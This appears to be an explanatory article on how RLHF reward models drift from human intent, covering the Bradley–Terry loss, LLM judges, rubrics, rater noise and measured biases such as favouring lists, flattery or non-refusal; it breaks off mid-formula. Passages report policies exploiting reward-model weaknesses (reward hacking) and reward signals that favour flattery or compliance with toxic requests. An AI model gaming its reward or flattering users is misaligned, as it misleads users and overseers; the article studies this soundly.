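# How Reward Models Drift from Human Intent: Learned Taste, Its Effects and Its Audit

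## How human judgements become a reward signal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like that response. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers. They then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which is the language model or image generator that the public uses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely used because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a kind tone or a passable poem, can't be checked against an answer key. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on the method, Lambert adds that people can pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

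In the classic version, the policy learns about people's wishes at this stage only through that one number. Turning those wishes into the number takes several steps, and most of them lose some information.

### From guidelines to preference pairs

The developer first writes down what a good response is. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), aims such as helpfulness and honesty usually go into guidelines, which crowdworkers then interpret. Outsiders rarely see these guidelines, but OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They gave pages of advice on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. The public copy later disappeared, and Lambert now hosts a recovered one.

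A rater sees a prompt with two responses, usually both from language models, and picks one. In a toy example from Lambert, one response is just "Paris." and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater picks the second. The record of that choice, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, both responses and a label for the winner, but not the rater's reason. The label would be the same whether the rater valued the extra facts or simply likes longer answers.

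The rating screen also affects what data is collected. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties, and many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, whatever the scale, so a strong preference and a near-tie can end up looking the same.

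Some annotation protocols are demanding, though raters can still err or drift from the guidelines. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to search the web for factual questions and to instruct a language model to run any code. Annotators could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. They also worked from criteria specific to each pair, which a language model had drafted and they could edit. So even in careful human annotation, some of the standard may come from a language model.

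### From pairs to a score

Developers build the reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. They replace the part that outputs probabilities for the next word with a small "head" that outputs a single number. Training on the preference pairs then adjusts the network so that these numbers agree with the labels as closely as possible.

The link between numbers and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $a$ for the response that won, $b$ for the one that lost, and $r$ for the reward. The formula needs only the gap between the two rewards, $d = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

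$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(d), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives $\sigma(0)$, an even chance that raters will prefer either one. If one response scores 1 higher than the other, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time. If it scores 0.4 higher, the prediction is about 60%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as rewards of −7 and −8.

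Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d).$$

The loss is small when the reward model gave the winner a clearly higher score, and large when it confidently backed the loser.

| Gap in reward | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Loss if it did win | Loss if it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
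| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training weights each pair's effect on the network by how improbable its label was under the current scores. A pair whose winner already leads by 1 gets a weight of 0.27, while a pair whose winner trails by 1 gets 0.73.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good responses in which only one uses a bulleted list, and they pick the one with the list 60% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the reward model scores that response about 0.4 higher. Such a model fits its training data correctly, but it has turned the raters' mild preference into a taste, meaning a consistent difference in reward for a feature of style when the substance is the same.

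Because the formula contains only a subtraction, a reward has no natural zero. Add 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and every prediction stays as it was. Add 10 for one prompt and take away 50 for another, and the same holds. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a published recipe for training a language model at Amazon, ran into this when they scored three public preference datasets with one of the Skywork reward models:

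| Dataset | Average reward, chosen responses | Average reward, rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

The average rejected response in the Arena data scores higher than the average chosen response in HelpSteer3. This doesn't show that the rejected Arena responses are better, because the two datasets use different prompts and nothing in the training ties their scales together. Within each row, the chosen responses do score higher, and the reward model learned to make this kind of comparison. Although the scores have no fixed zero, a gap of 1 always means predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response.

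### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is usually trained first on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the policy then generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new responses.

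Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was long the standard algorithm. Recent open recipes often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to one prompt and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Any constant added to every score for that prompt therefore cancels here too. Engineers can still make training depend on the arbitrary zero, by accident or for convenience. In their final run, Chang and colleagues cut the reward of over-long responses only where the raw score was positive, so the penalty depended on where zero happened to fall.

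That run also gives an idea of how far a reward model can move a policy. After 29 iterations against the Skywork model, the policy's win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, an automated benchmark of open-ended prompts.

A reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. If the policy's responses become too different from these, it can produce text that scores well but that nobody would choose. Developers often guard against this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward during training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. The lighter the penalty, the more the policy can change to increase its reward. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted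 by an exponential of the reward.

Chang and colleagues compared training with and without a very light penalty in another stage of their recipe, where the policy learned to answer questions by searching the web. Entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are, drifted from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and rose more gradually, to 0.94, with it.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score, however narrow the margin. Researchers also use the method to test reward models, and several benchmarks check whether the highest-scoring response from a larger set is a good one.

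### What scores responses in 2026

Developers now use the single-number reward model alongside several other signals, and some have replaced it entirely. These alternatives differ in how much learned taste can influence them.

Programs can check some answers directly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training in which a solution to a competitive-programming problem earns a reward of 1 if it gets full credit on the problem's tests and 0 otherwise. A rater's liking for confident prose doesn't affect this kind of reward, but it covers only tasks with a checkable result, which most conversation lacks.

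Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the policy's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the policy's probabilities, measured against the starting model's, serve as the reward. Christian and colleagues point out that this captures equivalent preferences from the data. A bias in the pairs therefore still reaches the policy, but there is no separate reward model to examine. Chang and colleagues decided against DPO because it learns from a fixed set of old responses, and they wanted the reward to act on what their policy currently writes.

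An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare responses. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces the practice to 2023, when researchers began using GPT-4 to score chatbot answers and using such scores in place of human feedback. A judge doesn't need its own preference pairs, but the underlying model has usually already undergone preference training. Judges can also be inconsistent. The one Chang and colleagues used for web search sometimes gave the same answer different grades.

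Generative reward models fall between the two. They are language models trained to write out an assessment before scoring. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. These models still learn from human choices. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained its model largely on HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, and cited several studies in which generative models generalised better than Bradley–Terry ones. It is not clear that this always holds, since Liu and colleagues reported in the same year that their plain Bradley–Terry models outperformed generative ones.

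*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning, reduced the problem but left "substantial failure cases", so the team built a bigger one.

Written rubrics seem to be the most direct way to bring the reward back in line with what developers intend. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, sometimes tailored to each question, and a language model checks the response against them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing scalar reward models with rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself judges the responses, after training that includes a small set of human annotations.

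Raters' taste can still enter the reward through the rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics earns reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. If raters favoured long reports, the model would be rewarded for criteria that happen to favour length. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares a reward built from rubrics with open reward models. For two of the three language models in the study, the rubric reward agreed with the open reward models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. The paper warns against reading this as success, because reward models trained on preference data can reward flattery.

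Developers combine these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the rewards used to train ChatGPT include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. A taste in one signal therefore matters more when that signal has more weight. Chang and colleagues trained on their signals in sequence and put the learned reward model last, because they considered it the easiest to game and wanted to expose the policy to it only briefly.

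Several training steps can separate a rater's choice from the released model. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, human choices helped train a generative reward model. Its scores, averaged over separate rubrics, were used to train an "alignment teacher". The final model then learned to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on 20% of the prompts in one stage and 30% in the next. A bias among the raters could survive all these steps, and the final model's training data would contain no preference pairs to trace it to.

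### Open reward models

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots rarely publish their reward models, so most measurements of learned taste come from open ones, whose weights anyone can download. *RubricBench* (2026) lists public reward models from NVIDIA, the nonprofit Ai2 and the Chinese project InternLM, so Christian and colleagues' 2025 statement that no major laboratory had released one no longer holds.

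Skywork-Reward-V2, which supplied the reward for Rufus-Air, is a family of eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Liu and colleagues trained them with the Bradley–Terry loss alone on 26 million preference pairs. People helped curate only an early pool of about a million pairs, and even there language models supplied the training labels, while human labels served mainly to guide and check them. The rest of the pairs were filtered and labelled without human supervision. The "human preference" in an open reward model is therefore often a language model's extrapolation from far fewer human decisions. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter version built on the Qwen3 language model chose the same response as people 70.6% of the time.

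Many open reward models also have common origins. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the standard leaderboard, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. The same taste appearing in ten of them may therefore be closer to one finding than to ten. Yet Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models and found large differences even between those with similar training. A result from one model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another, especially a private model whose size and training data are unknown. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot check whether a finished commercial model reflects the instructions its raters received.

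## What it means for a reward model to diverge from its raters' intent

Four things are easy to confuse: the developer's stated values, what a rater means by a choice, the label that records the choice, and the score that the reward model learns from many labels. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows the difference. A user feels tired and can't concentrate. One response urges the user to see a doctor now and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another also recommends a doctor, but in a reassuring tone. The developer's stated values might be accuracy, referral to experts and less anxiety for the patient, in no fixed order. Suppose a rater picks the reassuring response, perhaps to avoid frightening the user, or perhaps because it is shorter. The label records only that the rater chose this response. After training, the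 reward model gives it the higher score, which could be because of the tone, the length or the word "please".

A reward model can reproduce every label and still fail to reflect the developer's values if the labels don't reflect them. If a rater clicked on the wrong response, a model that contradicts the label can be closer to what the rater meant. Liu and colleagues report how often a Skywork model chose the same response as people, which measures only how well the model's scores match the labels.

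### The argument for trusting a reward model

Developers seldom spell out why a reward model's score deserves trust. The argument they rely on goes roughly like this:

1. Raters understand the developer's stated values and apply them.
2. The choices that raters make express those values.
3. The reward model learns the reasons for the choices, and not something that merely accompanies them.
4. It still scores by those reasons on responses unlike its training data.

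If all four premises hold, a response with a higher reward is better by the developer's standard. The first two premises are easy to confuse, but they differ because a rater may understand the guidelines perfectly and still pick the response that is nicer to read.

Stated values often don't settle which response is better, although Premise 1 assumes they do. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that even a perfectly clear principle can leave open what it requires in a particular case, or how much it weighs against another principle. To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project to write a model's principles with public input, and asked GPT-4o which response each principle favoured in pairs from two safety datasets. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses.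 In others, no principle favoured either response.

Longer guidelines don't obviously help, because adding principles leaves fewer cases without guidance but, as Buyl and colleagues point out, tends to create new conflicts. Current guidelines are already long. *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared twelve frontier models on scenarios that force a trade-off between principles, and found contradictions and ambiguities in existing specifications.

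Even where the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures probably overstate how often raters ignored their instructions, because the raters had not worked from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. I think premise 1 holds only as a narrower claim about cases that the stated values do settle.

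Raters may also read the same guideline differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so asking a rater the same question twice would not reveal the disagreement.

Their main objection is to premise 2, because a recorded choice may express no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot responses. One person scored the same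 reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

Those cases were selected for inconsistency, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. A second result is more worrying for reward models because the less consistent raters' scores were skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, these raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. The paper also acknowledges that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, as in many ordinary comparisons.

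A reward model can diverge from its raters' intent even when the raters judge well. If the more careful response in the training pairs is nearly always the longer one, a score that tracks care and a score that tracks length predict the labels about equally well. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on those predictions, so it does little to favor care over length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. They increased the length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness of a response, and correlated the change with people's choices and with the reward models'. On average, the correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and positive for the reward models (+0.36). Premise 2 may explain some of that gap, because the people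 who judged these pairs were not the ones who labelled the training data.

The trouble with premise 4 is that training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. The KL penalty is meant to limit this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Higher reward tends to go with better responses early in training, but not necessarily later.

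A test on a fixed set of responses may therefore miss the failure. Razeghi bounds how much the failure rate in use can differ from the rate in the test. If each response counts as either a failure or a success, the difference is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of responses, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. When the policy's responses barely resemble the test responses, this distance is close to 1, so a low failure rate in the test guarantees almost nothing about the rate in use.

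### Whose judgement counts

The argument above takes the developer's values as the standard, which fits only one of the three roles for raters that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Evidence can be about facts or about a community's views, and which of these it is about affects what counts as an error.

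| Account of annotation | The reward model diverges when it departs from | What disagreement among raters indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have chosen | Mistakes about the designers' wishes |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | At least one rater is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | The spread of views in that community | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
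| Authority | The decision of a representative group | Ordinary differences, for a fair procedure to settle |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits the extension account. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and one test for hiring raters was agreement with the researchers' own labels. In its early work on helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret those words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the workers as a source of evidence. Jury learning, a 2022 method from Gordon and colleagues, comes closer to the authority account because whoever deploys the system chooses which groups of raters should decide, and in what proportions.

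Premises 1 and 2 of the argument depend on which account of the raters' role we accept. If raters supply evidence about medicine, they need medical knowledge more than familiarity with the developer's guidelines. If they hold authority, they don't have to apply the developer's values, and what matters is whether their choices express their own. Premises 3 and 4 matter on every account, because a reward model that has learned to reward length instead of care doesn't reflect anyone's judgement.

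In Coyne's view, a lone crowdworker has no authority. Raters have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A company that selects raters for agreement with its staff can't defend a strange result as the public's decision.

Coyne recommends different accounts for different questions: mainly extension for tone, evidence about facts for medication doses, evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and authority for whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. This seems right, but a single reward may then combine judgements that should be held to different people's standards, and instructions to choose the more "helpful, truthful, and harmless" response don't specify whose standard raters should use.

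### Taste, bias, noise and disagreement

A reward model's taste is a bias if the people whose preferences the model is meant to represent would reject that taste. Measuring a taste requires only the reward model and pairs of responses that differ in style but not in substance, but calling it a bias also requires deciding whose preferences the model is meant to represent.

Noise is variation in labels that has no consistent direction, such as misclicks. Suppose raters would prefer one response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, but a random tenth of the labels are reversed. The response then wins about 68% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.8, so the preference is weaker but not reversed. Now suppose two responses are equally good and only one has a list, but in a tenth of comparisons raters pick the one with the list without reading either. The response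 with the list wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2. More data would measure this gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could have this kind of effect. If distressing work persistently shifts what raters reward, averaging over many raters would not remove the shift, even if each worked independently. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and has no evidence yet that it happens in preference data.

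Disagreement means that raters hold different preferences, each of which may be stable. Lists win 60% of comparisons if six raters in ten always choose lists and the other four always choose prose, but also if every rater chooses lists 60% of the time. The reward gap is 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether raters are divided or all mildly prefer lists. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes how hard it is for researchers to tell whether disagreement comes from differing opinions, low confidence or inconsistent work.

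Agreement among raters does not show that their labels are right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it captures the intended concept. Raters who all misread an instruction in the same way produce labels that are reliable but invalid.

### Two measurable definitions

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define bias by comparing a reward model with a judge. For an attribute $A$, such as list formatting, language models rewrite responses to make counterfactual pairs with and without it. $R(A)$ is the average reward of the version with $A$ minus that of the version without it. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with $A$, with a tie counting as half. The attribute is a bias if

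$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model used in place of people, so any taste it shares with the reward model would go undetected.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with people directly, using the majority of three human judgements for each pair. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version of response $i$ with the strengthened feature, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority prefers that version, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

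$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model favours the strengthened feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The ideal skew is the human skew, the average of $h_i$, rather than zero or 50%, because people sometimes have good reason to like the feature.

A reward model can match the human skew and still disagree with people about individual pairs. If each favours the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, their skews are identical, but miscalibration is 0 if these are the same 50 pairs and 100% if they are the opposite 50. In general, miscalibration is at least as large as the difference between the two skews, and it can be much larger. Zero miscalibration is also an unrealistic target when the human majority is narrow, since three other raters might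 have decided differently.

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a reward model's preference for lists is a taste but not a bias when readers also like lists, because a judge who shares their preference puts $J(A)$ above 0.5. Bharadwaj and colleagues' measures are consistent with this, with miscalibration of only about 15% for lists. But the two definitions can give different results. If readers chose lists in 60% of pairs and a reward model did so in 95%, there would be no bias by Wang and colleagues' test, even though the model's skew toward lists would exceed the readers' by 35 percentage points.

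Triple spaces between words are an easier case because nobody wants them. Wang and colleagues found that, on questions about politics, a Skywork reward model gave higher scores to text with triple spaces, while the judge chose such text in only 2% of pairs. That is a bias on any account of annotation. But the same reward model scored such text lower in workplace emails, so a verdict about bias applies only to a particular set of prompts. The bias may also do no harm if the policy never writes triple spaces.

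Whether a reward model's preference for flattery counts as a bias depends on the judge. It is not a bias if the judges are users who enjoy flattery, because $J(A)$ then exceeds 0.5, but it is a bias if the judge applies guidelines that forbid flattery. In the measured case, reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did (similar skew), but often in different responses (about 40% miscalibration).

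Votes against refusals fit these definitions least well. If a developer's guidelines require a refusal but users vote for the response that answers anyway, a reward model that learns from those votes has low miscalibration against the voters and high miscalibration against the developer. But turning a refusal into an answer changes the substance of the response, so a preference between them is not a taste, and no counterfactual pair can isolate it as a matter of style. Whether the reward model has diverged depends on who has the right to decide when a chatbot should refuse. For political questions, Coyne would give that decision to a representative public rather than to whichever users happen to vote.

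## When raters' choices depart from stated values

A preference label doesn't record the rater's reason, so it can't show on its own whether the rater applied the developer's stated values. Researchers long worked around this by picking one feature at a time, such as length or politeness, and checking whether it predicted which response raters preferred. This works only for features that somebody has already thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to generate candidate features, then measured how well each one predicts people's choices.

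### From pairs of responses to named features

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but people can't read the result. To make it readable, Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few of its 32 features, with an average of four allowed per pair. This limit tends to make each feature correspond to one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of that quality, negative if the second does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that way.

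A language model then describes each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature has a large value. To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each pair fits it better. The feature stays in the analysis only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. About 20 of the 32 features pass in a typical dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, though, so the descriptions are rough guides to what the features measure.

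The last step is a regression. Let $z$ be the feature's value for a pair and $\ell$ the difference in word count. Then

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient $\beta$ shows how strongly the feature predicts the winner once length is held constant. Without the length term, anything that usually comes with a longer answer would look popular.

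Movva and colleagues report most results as a change in win rate, which is how often a response wins when it has more of the feature minus how often it wins when it has less. A change of +19 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins roughly 60% of the time and the other wins roughly 40%.

The features miss part of what raters reward. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predict choices with an average score of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, which the paper calls LMArena, they recover 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. In HH-RLHF they recover only 30%, so most of what predicts choices there remains unidentified. The results are also correlations, so a feature that predicts the winner may not be the rater's reason for choosing it, though a reward model can still learn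 the feature.

### What a dataset can measure

Labels can reveal a preference about something only if it differs between the responses. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the labels can't show whether raters prefer secular or traditional values. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur in a dataset its measurable preferences. Its expressed preferences are the differences that also predict which response raters choose.

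What a developer can learn from raters' choices depends on where the responses come from. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets used the same wording to ask people to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ in content, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment. A developer who wanted to learn how people feel about refusals would learn little from Community Alignment, however many raters took part. Checking how the responses differ requires no labels, so a developer can do it before paying for any.

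### What raters express

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. The other three were Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data behind the Tulu 3 models. These are some of the effects in the five datasets that the paper discusses most:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
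|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
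| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Raters in every dataset favoured direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. That dataset also identifies its raters, so their preferences can be compared. They varied more on this feature than on any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. The strength of the preference also differed with age, gender and education. A single reward gap cannot distinguish this kind of division from a mild preference for lists shared by all raters.

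The largest effect in LMArena is a preference against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response had refused a toxic request and the other had often complied, and voters almost always chose the one that hadn't refused. The feature matches refusals only loosely, since it occurs in 16% of pairs while a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. Voters also marked down responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this effect stayed the same after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. HH-RLHF raters, by contrast, penalised compliance with violent or illegal requests. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train on opposite preferences about safety. Movva and colleagues later reversed some of the LMArena labels for this reason.

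LMArena's voters judge responses to their own prompts and have no developer's guidelines to apply, so premise 1 is false for them, and none of this shows them breaking a rule. The same is true of people who upvote comments on Reddit. Developers who train on such votes rely on premise 2 alone and hope that the voters happen to want what the guidelines ask for.

The uncertainty feature that HH-RLHF penalises covers both honest statements that the answer is unknown and deflection, where the model expresses confusion or asks a question back when it could have helped. Most guidelines ask raters to reject deflection. The 14-point penalty doesn't separate the two behaviours, so it isn't clear evidence that raters prefer overconfidence. A reward model may not separate them either, and may learn to penalise any expression of doubt.

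The 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment mostly reflects how relevant the responses were. Raters seem to have rejected advice that missed the question, which the model had supplied because its instructions called for diverse values. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping because sustainability should come first. When someone else asked how to build a website, the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Politics may still play some part, because the size of the effect varied with raters' political views. A reward model could carry the penalty over to questions that are about the environment.

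Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which response showed a given feature more strongly in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on LMArena, but it had the largest negative effect of all in PRISM, where people often discussed topics like abortion and religion. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's raters disliked them.

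The preferences people express depend on the setting, including its users, prompts and responses. A joke can be welcome in a casual thread and unwelcome in a conversation about abortion, so these reversals needn't mean that anyone chose badly. A reward model trained on a mixture of settings can learn when each preference applies only if the prompts contain enough clues.

### Whether raters' reasons match their choices

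Some of Community Alignment's raters explained why they preferred a response, so the researchers could compare these stated reasons with the features that the method had found without using them. A language model checked whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the features active in that pair of responses, and found a match for 60.4%. When the researchers substituted four random inactive features, the rate was 33.3%.

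The gap of 27 points is good evidence that the features are often about things raters noticed. One rater wrote that the list format made a planned cycling route easier to read, and the strongest feature in that pair was the use of a list. But the high rate for random features shows that a general description, such as "concrete, practical suggestions", can fit almost any explanation. The judging model was also told to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match a feature called "does not discuss AI". The 60.4% therefore measures how often raters mentioned the same subject as a feature, not how often their reasons agreed with the feature's effect on their choices.

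About 40% of raters' explanations matched none of the 32 features. Some were short or vague, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are poor at describing their own reasoning. A mismatch could mean that the rater chose for a reason they didn't report, or that the set of features was too small to include the reason they gave.

### Confident wording

A more direct test of premise 1 gives raters an explicit criterion and checks whether they apply it correctly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark whether responses contained errors such as false statements or contradictions. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5. The researchers had given the language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each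 type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers acknowledge that they weren't unbiased checkers. The responses also came from models that are now very old, so the size of the effect may be different today. Still, these raters had a clear instruction and applied it differently depending on tone.

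Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests how this happens. They sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as less relevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their ratings of specific qualities.

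Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores, because better responses may also sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did, but part of that difference may be a measurement artefact. Raters agreed less about which responses contained factual errors than about which were refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy error labels make the effect of errors look smaller. Raters also can't mark a response down for an error they didn't notice.

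In Movva and colleagues' data, Reddit users preferred answers without hedging, but PRISM's raters gave lower scores to responses that asserted definite opinions on contested subjects. The PRISM finding is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' result if a confident tone misleads people mainly about facts they would have to look up, such as dates. They can tell that a response has taken sides on abortion just by reading it.

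### Familiar wording

People may also favour text because it is typical of what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They base the idea on older findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To test whether this affects preference data, they write the reward as

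$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

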